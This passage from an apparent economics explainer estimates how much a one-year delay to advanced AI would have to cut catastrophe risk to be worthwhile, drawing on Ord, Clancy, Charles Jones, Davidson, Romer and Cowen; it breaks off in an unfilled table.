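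According to the same essay, self-destruction might be, say, 15 times more likely than an end from external causes, while futures that end externally might be only ten times as valuable as those that end in self-destruction. If that factor of ten applies to the final year, the expected loss of that year is smaller than the gain of an ordinary year now, so the delay is a net gain.

### Protection against other dangers

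Progress may also make the future longer. A more advanced civilisation could deflect asteroids or survive a supervolcano, and a year's delay would leave people exposed to such threats for one more year. Ord finds this idea intriguing but doubts that the effect is large. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries and typical mammal species survive 10,000, so he puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001% a year. Even if advanced AI would remove this risk completely, including it would raise the break-even cut in AI risk by at most 0.0009 percentage points.

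Human-made dangers are probably larger. AI might help to prevent a nuclear war or contain an engineered pandemic, and a year's delay would mean a year without that help. If these dangers had a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity's future, and AI would end them, the threshold would rise by 0.09 points. The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, but the effect matters because it doesn't shrink as the future gets longer. For a future of a million years, the 0.09-point increase is more than a thousand times as large as either threshold in the earlier table. A delay would then be worthwhile only if it reduced AI risk by more than the risk from everything else during the wait.

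Bostrom distinguishes a *state risk*, which builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from a *transition risk*, which they face once, when they take a particular step. A nuclear arsenal poses a state risk, so each extra year with it adds to the total risk. The AI catastrophe in the running example is a transition risk, so waiting a year only postpones it, unless people use the year to reduce it.

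*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* summarises an argument by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster progress could lower the total risk. People would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and as they grew richer they would be willing to pay more for safety. The first effect applies only to state risks. The second is a reason to want growth in general, and ordinary economic growth would continue during a year of AI delay. Turning money into safety also takes time. The same essay acknowledges that haste tends to make people less reflective and more careless.

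### Would the world stay a year behind?

Ord's argument for a moving end date requires the one-year difference to last until the end of humanity. Some readers of his essay find this hard to believe. The measurable effects of most good works, such as health programmes, fade within decades or at most centuries, so it seems strange that a year gained or lost now would still matter in a million years.

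The comparison with health programmes is not close. Ord imagines moving the "entire internal clock of civilisation", so that everything people know and can do arrives on a different date, whereas a clinic in one town doesn't change the state of human knowledge. How good life is in the year 3000 will depend on what people have discovered and built by then, not on the date itself. If they started a year late, they will probably have discovered and built a little less.

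This can still hold when random events affect the future. The expected value of the future is the sum of what people achieve before they reach some later stage and what they achieve afterwards. A longer wait adds to the first part. It doesn't change the second part if what happens after that stage depends only on having reached it, and if people are almost certain to reach it eventually. The second condition is more doubtful. If a society that stands still tends to decline, or if it might destroy itself while it waits, a delay could mean that it never reaches that stage.

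A better reason to doubt that an AI delay would leave the world permanently behind is that the delayed world could catch up, using chips and algorithms accumulated during the pause. Ord's calculation for advances that wear off also applies, in reverse, to delays. If the delayed world rejoins the original path, the end date is unchanged, so people get one more year at today's level and one less at the level they had reached when they caught up.

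Catching up therefore has two opposite effects. It removes the extra year that makes the threshold negative, but if it happens early, while life is only a little better than today, the loss is small. Suppose the world catches up when welfare has reached 1.2, and a good future lasts about a century at an average welfare of 2. The threshold is then about 0.04 points, a tenth of the figure for a delay that lasts until a fixed end date.

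### When pure postponement is the right description

Pure postponement is an accurate description only if later progress has to wait for AI, which is partly true at best. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, finds little good analysis of how much benefit the world would lose for each month of a pause. He imagines a pause in which the strongest existing models are available to everyone, and people can keep adapting them with a small fraction of the computing power used to train them. Hospitals and companies are still learning to use the AI they have, so welfare could keep rising during such a pause. If welfare averaged 1.1 in the waiting year instead of 1, and nothing else changed, the threshold at a 2% discount rate would fall from 0.81 to 0.71 points.

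Institutions and safety research would also advance during the year, while the most dangerous technology stood still. Ord calls changing the order of progress *differential progress*, and thinks it may be much more valuable than moving everything at once. His argument about uniform delay doesn't settle whether delaying AI alone is good. That depends mostly on what people do with the extra year, which the calculation includes in Δ.

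A delay that destroyed something irreplaceable would not be a pure postponement either. For example, our descendants might be able to settle fewer worlds because they set out later. Stars also burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. Bostrom estimated this kind of loss from delay in 2003.

The present year must also be worth having, because a delay with a moving end date adds a year of life as it is now. Someone who thinks that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs all the good in human lives would see that extra year as a harm. If its value were −1 instead of 1, the threshold for a century-long future with a moving end date would be half a percentage point above zero instead of half a percentage point below. Such a person would want to get past the present sooner, provided they also expected progress to end factory farming.

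*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* makes a more sweeping objection. It argues that we are profoundly uncertain about the long-term effects of speeding up or slowing down AI, and that we should be very reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on living people for benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full. This is a good reason not to rely on a threshold of 0.00000004 points, but a weaker reason to reject delay, because an AI catastrophe would also kill living people, and soon. Someone who trusts predictions for only a century can set T at 100 and ignore everything later. With a fixed end date, the threshold is then 0.4 points, which is small but far from negligible.

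Finally, pure postponement treats people as interchangeable, because the calculation adds up welfare year by year regardless of whose it is. If a woman dies during the year of delay from a disease that AI would have cured, and someone born centuries later enjoys an extra year in her place, total welfare may be the same even though she never receives the postponed benefits.

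## Delay as a permanent loss in the level of output

Suppose the world never makes up for a year without advanced AI, so people are always poorer than they would have been. In the running example, consumption stays 8% lower forever, and the break-even cut in risk is about 1.2 percentage points. If the gap slowly closes instead, the break-even cut is about 0.5 points. For someone who thinks that value is proportional to output, the permanent loss requires a cut of 7.8 points. The break-even cut therefore depends on whether the delayed world ever catches up and on how much extra income is worth to people who already have a fair amount.

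### What a year of progress is worth

In April 2026 Matt Clancy, an economist at the Abundance and Growth Fund of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimated the value of a brief rise in growth in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*. He supposed that American income per person grows by 2.1% for one year instead of the usual 2%, and that growth then returns to 2%.

Output per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1% is worth $90 to each American in the first year. Later growth starts from a higher base, so people stay 0.1% ahead. Clancy compares this to a runner who sprints briefly and then returns to the old pace, but stays ahead of where they would have been without the sprint. The average American is about 40 and might retire at 65, so they would get an extra $90 a year for 25 years. Across 340 million people, that comes to $765 billion.

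Clancy then adds a health benefit. American life expectancy has long risen by about 0.1 years every year, and he assumes that medical progress is the main cause. Growth of 2.1% is 5% faster than growth of 2%, so he assumes that medical progress also speeds up by 5%, which adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to each life. The US health department values a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. At the lowest value, 1.8 days are worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion for the country. The two benefits together are worth about $1.2 trillion.

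Clancy admits that his estimate ignores discounting, people not yet born and changes in population, and that it keeps the gain at $90 a year although the gain would grow with incomes. He also built a web tool that drops these simplifications. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) explains that the tool projects two paths over 300 years, one with the burst of growth and one without, and calculates how much cash, paid out today, would make people on the second path as well off as those on the first. On its default settings, the tool again gives $1.2 trillion.

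The simpler calculation gives a first estimate of the break-even risk reduction. A burst of growth that is 5% faster than usual adds a twentieth of a normal year's progress, so losing the whole year would cost 20 times what the burst is worth, or about $25 trillion ($73,200 per American). If a catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, and we valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $3,400 trillion. The loss from a year without progress is 0.73% of that, so the year would be worth giving up if doing so cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.73 percentage points. Allowing for a 10% baseline risk lowers the threshold to 0.66 points.

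### How well the estimate scales

Multiplying by 20 causes little error. An economy that skips a year of 2% growth ends up 1.96% smaller, which is close to the 2% you get by multiplying 0.1% by 20. The larger problems come from combining Clancy's figures with the value of a statistical life.

He counts 25 years of extra income because he stops at retirement, but a catastrophe would take about 40 years of life from the average American, and retired people also benefit from a richer economy. If the extra income lasted 40 years, the loss would be about $100,000 per person and the threshold would be 1.0 points before adjusting for the baseline risk.

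A life-year also has to have the same value whether it is lost to delay or to a catastrophe. That value then cancels out. Losing 0.1 years from a remaining 40 is a loss of 0.25%, whatever a year is worth, so health contributes 0.25 points to the threshold. Applying the health department's highest figure of $1.5 million per life-year only to the lost health benefit would make that loss $150,000 per person and appear to raise the threshold to almost 2 points. But at that figure, 40 years of life would be worth $60 million, six times the value we have used for a death.

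The calculation also compares American gains with American deaths, although an AI catastrophe would kill about eight billion people. The threshold would be about 0.03 points if only Americans gained from progress and every life counted equally, but new technology spreads to other countries. In *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2022) assumes that a 10% rise in productivity in the leading countries eventually raises productivity worldwide by 7%, though he calls the figure arbitrary. If he is about right, most people share in both the benefit and the danger, so the size of the population has little effect on the threshold.

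A bigger difficulty is that ordinary growth of 2% would continue during a year of AI delay, so people would lose only what AI would have added. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that the distinction between delaying AI and stopping all progress will matter less over time. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour would make growth about ten times faster, so stopping AI would stop nearly all growth. The essay compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880.

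If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay would lose 8 percentage points of growth, four times the loss from Clancy's full year. If medicine would speed up by the same factor, the threshold in the running example would be about 2.7 points. That is probably too high, because the calculation treats every extra dollar as equally valuable. This assumption matters for an extra $7,200 a year, though not for an extra $90.

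### Krier's argument and Nadeau's reply

Clancy's estimate soon entered the debate about pausing AI. *Séb Krier* (Krier, 2026), a post reprinted in June by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, praised the article and repeated its result. Krier, who works on AI policy, wrote that talk of a pause made him think of the enormous value lost over time, the poverty that would persist and the deaths that slower medical progress would cause. He accepted that a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but thought that "the evidentiary bar for delaying technological development should obviously be pretty high". Max Nadeau, who works on AI safety, replied that the gain from a burst of growth is not permanent, and cited Ord's essay on advancing progress.

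Krier's assumption of permanence is common in economics. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, start from it to estimate what society gains from research. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who writes about AI risk.) Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020) explains their formula by imagining people who invest in innovation for one year and learn to rotate their crops. If this makes the economy g% more productive forever, and the discount rate is r%, the gain is worth g/r of a year's output. With g at 1.8 and r at 5, that is 36% of a year's output. The year of innovation costs about 2.7% of a year's output, so the benefits are about 13 times the costs.

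Ord's essay only partly supports Nadeau. Ord expects a uniform advance to last, but thinks that if only some fields move ahead, the others may hold them back. By the same reasoning, if only AI were delayed, other fields would keep moving, and their progress might help AI advance faster afterwards. This makes catching up more likely than if all of civilisation had stood still for a year, but it doesn't show how long catching up would take.

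Nadeau's objection also has only a limited effect on the trillion-dollar figure, because Clancy's simpler calculation requires the income gain to last only 25 years. If the gain shrank by 3% a year, its value over that period would fall from $765 billion to about $540 billion. With the health benefit unchanged, the total would still be about $1 trillion. In *What is progress worth?*, an explainer for the web tool, Clancy says that the underlying model has separate settings for durable and transitory boosts, and that the choice between them doesn't change the qualitative result.

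A more serious weakness in Krier's argument is that a trillion dollars is small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. At $10 million a life, preventing the deaths of all Americans is worth about 2,700 times as much as Clancy's burst of growth. Giving up that burst would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points. Even giving up a whole year of ordinary progress would be worthwhile if it cut a 10% risk by about a fifteenth. Krier may be right that advocates of a pause should have to produce good evidence, but they would need to show only a fairly small reduction in risk.

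### Jones's stopping rule

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models people choosing how long to use a dangerous AI that makes them richer. It assumes that consumption grows at a rate g while they use the AI, and that each year of use carries a risk h of killing everyone. If they survive and switch it off, their consumption stays constant forever, so each year of AI they give up leaves them with permanently lower consumption. *American Economic Review: Insights* later published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

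Starting from consumption of c₀, people who use the AI for T years and survive will consume

c = c₀e^(gT)

Their chance of surviving is e^(−hT). If u(c) is the welfare that a person gets each year from consuming c, and death counts as zero, expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−hT) × u(c)

Using the AI for slightly longer has two effects. The extra risk reduces expected welfare in proportion to h × u(c). The extra growth increases it in proportion to g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. Using the AI for longer is therefore worthwhile as long as

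h × u(c) < g × c × u′(c)

The value of a life-year, v, is u(c) divided by c × u′(c). This converts the welfare from a year of life into years of consumption. Dividing both sides of the inequality by u(c) gives the rule

h < g/v

If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the highest acceptable risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. At that risk, the expected loss is 1.7% of six years of consumption, which equals the gain of 10% of one year's consumption.

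The running example's value of six comes from this paper, where it is $250,000 for a year of life divided by average American consumption of about $40,000. Jones's later figures give a value of four and a half, which would make the limit 2.2% a year.

The limit falls as people get richer, because a year of life becomes more valuable and extra consumption matters less. People should stop when v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches g/h. If growth (g) is 10% and the risk (h) is 1% a year, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

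Jones compares three utility functions. Under *logarithmic utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The other two have steeper diminishing returns, measured by a *risk-aversion coefficient*. With a coefficient of 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much after consumption doubles, and with a coefficient of 3, an eighth as much. The table shows his results for a risk of 1% a year.

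| Utility function | Years of AI use | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Coefficient of 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| Coefficient of 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Under logarithmic utility, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction because the value of a life-year rises very slowly as they get richer. Consumption must grow 55-fold to raise v from six to ten. With a coefficient of 2, v rises almost in line with consumption, and a 57% increase is enough.

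These results are also very sensitive to the annual risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop immediately under all three functions, because 2% is above the starting limit of 1.7%. A fairly small disagreement about the risk can therefore change the answer from 40 years of AI to none. Jones says both risks are "completely made up" and that he chose them to illustrate how the model works.

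Jones's rule does not directly apply to the choice of whether to delay AI by a year. In his model, each year of use is equally dangerous whenever it happens, so waiting has no safety benefit. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if people can use the time to make AI safer, and Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma'*, includes pauses. The ratio g/v in Jones's rule still applies to a delay, because it is the share of people's welfare that a year of growth adds, and therefore the share they lose if they never get that year back.

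### The threshold in the running example

In the running example, AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, so a one-year delay costs 8% of consumption. A year of life is worth six years of consumption, which means that losing 8% of a year's consumption is about as bad as losing 8%/6, or 1.33%, of the year itself. If the loss is permanent, ℓ is 1.33%, and the general formula gives

Δ* = 0.9 × 0.0133/0.9867

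or about 1.2 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk of catastrophe below about 8.8%.

If value is proportional to output, an 8% loss of output is an 8% loss of value. The threshold is then 0.9 × 0.08/0.92, or 7.8 points, so a year's delay would have to cut the risk from 10% to 2.2%. This is equivalent to setting v to one instead of six. It is hard to reconcile with how people behave, since it implies that losing half of one's income is as bad as losing half of one's remaining life. People pay far more to avoid small risks of death than this would imply.

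Treating value as proportional to output makes more sense if a bigger economy supports more people instead of making the same people richer. An economy that is 8% smaller might support 8% fewer lives, each as good as before. Whether that would lose 8% of the value depends on how much it matters that extra people exist, which the value of a statistical life does not measure.

### Why the length of the future drops out

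If delay permanently reduces welfare by a fixed fraction, a longer future increases the loss from delay and the loss from a catastrophe in the same proportion. Losing 1.33% of welfare every year adds up to 1.33 years' worth of welfare over a century and about 13,300 years' worth over a million years, but a catastrophe would also destroy 10,000 times as much welfare if the future lasted a million years instead of a century.

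The discount rate also cancels. In Jones and Summers' formula, a permanent gain of g% is worth g/r and all output is worth 1/r, so the gain is always g% of the total. In Charles Jones's model, population size and the discount rate both drop out because they scale the benefit of growth and the loss from extinction by the same factor.

The threshold therefore stays at 1.2 points as the future gets longer, whereas for a pure postponement without discounting it shrinks towards zero. Someone who expects a million-year future needs a strong reason to think the loss would be permanent. They would have to believe that a one-year delay now will deprive our descendants of the equivalent of 13,300 years of welfare, and that nobody will close the gap in all that time.

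A fixed percentage loss of consumption is the same as a fixed percentage loss of welfare if consumption would otherwise stay constant, as it does in Jones's model after people switch off the AI. But if consumption keeps growing, an 8% loss matters less and less compared with everything else people have. The next table shows how the threshold for a permanent 8% loss of consumption depends on how rich people are.

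| Consumption, relative to today | Logarithmic utility | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Twice as high | 1.1 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Ten times as high | 0.9 points | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |

The values in the first row are all the same because Jones adjusts each function to match today's value of a life-year. The functions give different results for people much richer than we are, for whom we have no evidence. If growth continued at 2% a year after the 8% loss, and we discounted later welfare at 2%, the threshold would be about 1.0 points under logarithmic utility and 0.6 points with a coefficient of 2.

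### Poverty and deaths

The threshold is higher for poor people, whom Krier is concerned about. Under logarithmic utility, a person who consumes a tenth as much as the average American values a year of life at about 3.7 years of consumption. Losing 8% of consumption then lowers their welfare by 2.2%, and the threshold is 2.0 points instead of 1.2. Jones also concludes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble on AI for a much higher standard of living. This assumes that the extra growth would reach them.

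His more sharply curved functions are a poor guide to how much the world's poor would gain or lose from a delay. With a coefficient of 2, the value of a life-year falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means billions of people would be no worse off dead. The function may still describe how Americans value small changes in their own income.

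The calculation so far also leaves out the lives that AI could save. Including them greatly increases the one-off risk of extinction that Jones thinks people should accept. With a coefficient of 2, the maximum acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI only raises growth to 10%, but 29% if it also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. With a coefficient of 3, the maximum rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Medical progress matters so much because lives saved and lives lost are "in the same units".

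These limits compare AI with a permanent ban, so they are far too high for a one-year delay. If people had to wait one year for the lower death rate, an extra 0.5% of them would die. In Jones's model, births are proportional to population, so the population would be 0.5% smaller at every later date. Adding this permanent level loss to the 1.33% loss from lower consumption raises ℓ to about 1.83% and the threshold from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

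This probably overstates the effect. Jones gives everyone the same chance of dying, but most people who die are old and have fewer years to lose. Many would have had no more children, so their deaths do not make later generations smaller. If the number of births each year is fixed, the population eventually returns to its old path, so the loss is temporary.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would make them more cautious. If we counted extinction as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the threshold would be about half as high.

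### If the gap closes

Growth models in which ideas get harder to find support Nadeau's doubts that the loss would be permanent. Davidson defines an idea as something that raises productivity by 1%. Using US evidence from 1930 to 2015 on how much research it takes to find one, he concludes that finding the next idea becomes about five times as hard each time productivity doubles.

This helps an economy that has fallen behind, because the easier ideas are still there to find. In the model behind Davidson's estimate, the research needed for each new idea rises with productivity to the power of 2.4. If productivity is 1% lower than it would have been, ideas are about 2.4% easier to find. Research that would have raised productivity by 1% a year then raises it by 1.024%. The 1% gap shrinks by 0.024 percentage points in the first year, or 2.4% of its size. If productivity normally grows by 1.25%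 a year, the gap shrinks by 3% a year.

If the gap closes at 3% a year, half of it is gone after 23 years and about 95% after a century. Davidson describes the same process for extra research today, which uses up easy ideas that future researchers would otherwise have found, so its percentage effect on income fades towards zero. He finds that most of the benefit comes in the first hundred years, even though he discounts the future by only 0.2% a year.

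A fading loss is worth less than a permanent one. If the gap closes at a rate of κ a year, and the discount rate is ρ, the total loss is the permanent loss multiplied by

ρ/(ρ + κ)

With a discount rate of 2% and a closing rate of 3%, this factor is 0.4. The loss in the running example falls from 1.33% of welfare to 0.53%, and the threshold falls from 1.2 points to about 0.5. The table gives results for other closing rates, assuming that consumption would otherwise stay constant.

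| Share of the gap that closes each year | Threshold, with a life-year worth six years of consumption | Threshold, with value proportional to output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 points | 7.8 points |
| 1% | 0.8 points | 5.1 points |
| 3% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 5% | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 10% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |

Even slow catching up makes a large difference, because much of a permanent loss falls far in the future. It also makes the threshold depend again on how long humanity lasts. Without discounting, if the gap starts at 8% and closes by 3% a year, people lose the equivalent of about 0.44 years of welfare, however long humanity lasts. The threshold is then about 0.4 percentage points if the future lasts a century and 0.04 if it lasts a thousand years, almost the same as for a pure postponement with a fixed end date.

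But Davidson's model may not describe a delay to AI well. He estimates the effect of a little extra research today while holding research in later years fixed. Advanced AI would do research itself, and a richer economy could build more AI. If AI arrives a year late, the world may therefore have less research capacity for many years. Davidson thinks this kind of feedback made research much more valuable in the past, when new ideas led to more people and more researchers. If AI research capacity stays a full year behind, the rest of the economy stays behind too, and the gap does not close while growth remains exponential.

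The threshold depends on what happens during the delay. If companies keep building data centres and making better chips, they could run almost as many AI researchers after the delay as they would have without it. The delayed world would then have nearly the same research capacity and easier ideas left to find, so it would catch up. If AI had raised productivity growth to 5% a year by then, the gap would close by about 12% a year, and the threshold would be only 0.2 points. If investors abandoned the industry instead, capacity would take longer to recover and the threshold would be closer to 1.2 points.

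Davidson briefly considers that research today could bring forward advanced AI. This could make the research much more valuable than his main estimate implies. But he reports that in that case Open Philanthropy saw a stronger case for reducing AI's long-term risks than for making it arrive sooner.

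## Delay as a permanent loss in the growth rate

If a one-year delay leaves the economy growing at 1.9% a year instead of 2% forever, the break-even cut in risk is about 0.65 percentage points at a 2% discount rate. This is less than the break-even cut for a permanent 8% loss of consumption. Without discounting, it rises towards 4.7 points, and if value is proportional to output, it can exceed the entire baseline risk. The high figures depend on growth never ending and on one year's delay slowing the economy in every later year. There is little evidence that a delay would have such a lasting effect.

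### A gap that keeps widening

The gap between the two economies is 1% after 10 years, 9% after 100 and 39% after 500. It reaches 8%, the size of the immediate loss in the running example, after about 85 years.

Under logarithmic utility, steady growth raises welfare by the same amount each year. If a year of life today is worth v, a year of life t years from now is worth v + gt, where g is the growth rate. A fall of ε in the growth rate lowers that by εt. Discounting every later year at ρ and adding up gives

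value of the future = v/ρ + g/ρ²

loss from slower growth = ε/ρ²

and the lost fraction is the second divided by the first:

ℓ = ε/(vρ + g)

With v at 6, both rates at 2% and ε at 0.1%, this is 0.001/0.14, or 0.71%. The threshold is then 0.9 × 0.0071/0.9929, or about 0.65 points. At this discount rate, the slowdown is as bad as an immediate, permanent loss of about 5% of consumption. If AI raised growth to 10% and the delay held it at 9.5%, the threshold would be 2.1 points.

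As the discount rate approaches zero, ℓ rises to ε/g, which is 5%, and the threshold rises to 4.7 percentage points. The value of a life-year no longer matters, because nearly all welfare in an endless future comes from growth that hasn't happened yet, and the delay removes a twentieth of that growth.

### If value rises in step with output

If value is proportional to output, the future is worth 1/(ρ − g) years of today's output, and the lost fraction is

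ℓ = ε/(ρ − g + ε)

At a discount rate of 5%, a one-year delay would have to cut catastrophe risk by 3 percentage points to be worthwhile. At 3%, it would have to cut the risk by 9 points, and below about 2.9%, even removing the whole 10% risk would not justify the delay.

The calculation stops giving a usable answer at a discount rate of 2%. Without a delay, growth exactly cancels discounting, so every later year counts as much as this one and the total is infinite. The delayed future, growing at 1.9%, is worth 1,000 years of today's output. Taken literally, this means we should go ahead without delay even if catastrophe were 99% likely, since a 1% chance of an infinite total is worth an infinite amount. If the discount rate is 1.9% or lower, both totals are infinite and the fraction lost is undefined.

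### Cowen's case for lasting growth

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues in his book *Stubborn Attachments* that societies should aim for the highest growth they can sustain within the limits set by human rights. In his summary for Cato Unbound (2019), he starts with the fact that most policies help some people and harm others, which makes it hard to call them good overall. Comparing a much richer society with a much poorer one is easier, because nearly everyone is better off in the richer one. Few people would prefer the Denmark of 1930 to the Denmark of today. Over a long enough period, a small difference in growth rates produces a gap that large, so we can say the faster path is better without weighing each winner against each loser.

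If annual American growth had been one percentage point lower from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen uses a threefold difference in income as a demanding test of when one society is clearly better off than another. One extra percentage point of annual growth would produce that difference in 110 years, and two extra points would do so in 55. Cowen gives future welfare the same weight as present welfare, so a benefit that takes a century to arrive still counts in full. He also thinks that wealth supports creativity, tolerance and the freedom to leave one's birthplace. Someone who values these for their own sake has more reason to want growth than logarithmic utility implies.

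For infinite futures, Cowen suggests an *overtaking criterion*, which prefers one path to another if the first path's running total of value eventually moves ahead and stays there. He would accept a lead that lasted a century or two. If value is measured by expected output, the criterion favours not delaying, because growth of 2% with a 10% risk of catastrophe overtakes growth of 1.9% with no risk after about 150 years. Under logarithmic utility, the delayed path stays ahead if delay cuts the risk by more than 4.7 percentage points, the same threshold as before.

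Which of these results applies depends on whether we are adding up output or welfare. Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it*, a reply to the book, criticizes Cowen for sometimes switching between the two. It suggests that once people have the basic necessities, doubling their income might raise their welfare by only 1% or 2%, compared with about 12% in the running example. With Econlib's figures, the threshold at a 2% discount rate would be only 0.06 to 0.13 points.

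Cowen's argument is also weaker for small changes in growth, because a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 1,100 years to make one society three times as rich as another. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), Cowen says there is at least a 10% chance that civilisation will fall back to a much poorer and more violent state within a thousand years. He calls a short time horizon the main rival to his view and admits that he hasn't refuted it. He answers that even if the probability of decline were 37%, the chance of progress would still dominate the expected value.

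Cowen's position is compatible with caution, because his rule is to maximise *sustainable* growth and a catastrophe would end growth altogether. He cites the Shah of Iran, who modernised his country so fast that growth collapsed after the revolution. Someone who followed Cowen's rule, used logarithmic utility and expected endless growth should accept 1.9% growth instead of 2% if this halved a 10% risk of catastrophe.

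### What could make the slowdown last

Compounding makes a lower growth rate costly only if growth stays lower, unlike the one-year change in Clancy's estimate.

Cowen's evidence that economic changes last is mostly about levels. He says that people rarely lose good ideas, and mentions a paper finding that a region's success in the year 500 helps to predict its success today. This suggests that a region that falls behind may stay behind, which is a reason to fear a permanent level loss, but it doesn't show that the region will fall further behind every year. A permanent loss in the growth rate would require something to keep holding growth down long after the delay is over.

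Regulation could turn a one-year delay into a permanent loss in the growth rate. Suppose a government creates a licensing system for the year of delay and then keeps it, so that every later AI project takes longer and fewer people attempt one. The harm would come from the rules that remained, so a law that expired after a year would avoid much of it.

The delay might also strengthen or weaken institutions. Cowen regards good institutions and culture as among the main sources of growth, and thinks that investing in them is usually the best thing we can do for the distant future. If officials learned from a pause that they could stop any unsettling technology, growth might suffer for generations. But an AI disaster could make the public far more hostile to new technology than an orderly pause would.

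Lost research capacity is probably easier to repair. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, points out that a person's skills die with them, whereas a design or a scientific law survives and anyone can use it. A year's pause could break up research teams and lead students to train for other careers, but later students could still learn from the published work. Growth would stay lower only if research became permanently less attractive.

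### Romer and Jones on lost research

Noahpinion's *Book Review* (2019), another reply to Cowen, warns that policies meant to promote sustained growth may slow it instead. It makes an exception for science and technology, on the grounds that they are more likely than not to raise growth in the very long run. If so, delaying AI is more worrying than most bad economic policies. How worrying it is depends on how research produces growth.

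In Romer's model, researchers build on everything that earlier researchers discovered, so the same effort produces more new ideas as knowledge accumulates. The growth rate of knowledge is

δ × H

where H is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ is its productivity. Twice as much research means twice the growth rate, for as long as the extra research continues. If half of all researchers stopped work for a year and then returned, growth would fall from 2% to 1% for that year and then recover, leaving output about 1% lower forever. To keep growth at 1.9%, research would have to stay 5% lower forever. So even in Romer's model, a temporary interruption does not lower long-run growth unless it causes a lasting fall in research.

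Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argues that evidence from industrialised countries contradicts the prediction that more research means permanently faster growth. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, observes that American growth stayed roughly stable while education and the share of effort going into research both rose. In his version of the model, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and ultimately on population growth, so a permanent 5% cut in the number of researchers lowers the level of output but does not change its long-run growth rate.

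With Davidson's estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, that 5% cut would eventually make output about 2% lower, and the threshold would be 0.2 points. In Romer's model, the same cut would lower growth to 1.9% forever, and the threshold would be 0.65 points.

Advanced AI could alter Jones's conclusion about population. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, raises the possibility that AI will assist or replace human researchers. The research workforce could then grow as fast as people built computers to run it. A rule that permanently limited that expansion would lower long-run growth even in Jones's model, whereas delaying its start by a year would not.

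A short delay could still have a permanent effect if it pushed the world past a point of no return. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises a model with such a trap. If birth rates stay too low, the population shrinks, people stop producing new ideas and living standards stop rising. A society that adopts the best policy too late can remain trapped. The delay in that model is to the policy that would prevent the decline, not to AI. Since populations shrink over generations, a single year would matter only if the world were already very close to the point of no return.

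### How strong the evidence is

Some evidence supports Romer. *R&D Policy and Schumpeterian Growth* finds, in data on American manufacturing industries, that tax credits for research have long-lasting effects on growth, while more generous subsidies raise it only in the short run. The paper concludes that the results support theories in which policy can change growth permanently, but describes the effect as "persistent, if not permanent".

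In Jones's model, even temporary effects on growth can last a long time. He thinks American growth has been above its long-run rate for more than 50 years, as education improved and research expanded. It is therefore hard to tell a permanent change in growth from one that fades slowly using only a few decades of data. A change of 0.1 percentage points would be especially hard to detect. If growth typically varies by two percentage points from year to year, and each year is independent, detecting it with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 years of data.

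The case for expecting a lasting slowdown therefore depends more on predictions about politics than on growth theory. In both models, losing a year can cause one under some conditions, but normally does not. A 10% chance that the delay would permanently lower growth by 0.1 percentage points would add about 0.06 points to the threshold. A 10% chance that it would lead to a much more restrictive regime, with growth held at 1.5%, would add about 0.3 points.

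### If growth reaches a ceiling

Romer acknowledges that he assumes unlimited growth rather than proving it, and that theory cannot settle whether research opportunities will run out. The assumption becomes very hard to believe over long periods. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, people would consume about 10⁸⁶ times as much as they do today.

Suppose instead that consumption can rise only a thousandfold. At 2% growth, people reach that ceiling in roughly 350 years. At 1.9%, they reach it about 18 years later, so the lower growth rate causes only a delay. Under logarithmic utility, the total loss equals the value of about five years of life at the ceiling, because the gap in utility between the two paths is small for most of the climb.

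The next table shows the threshold without discounting, if humanity's end date is fixed.

| Length of a good future | Logarithmic utility, no ceiling | Logarithmic utility, with ceiling | Value proportional to output, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
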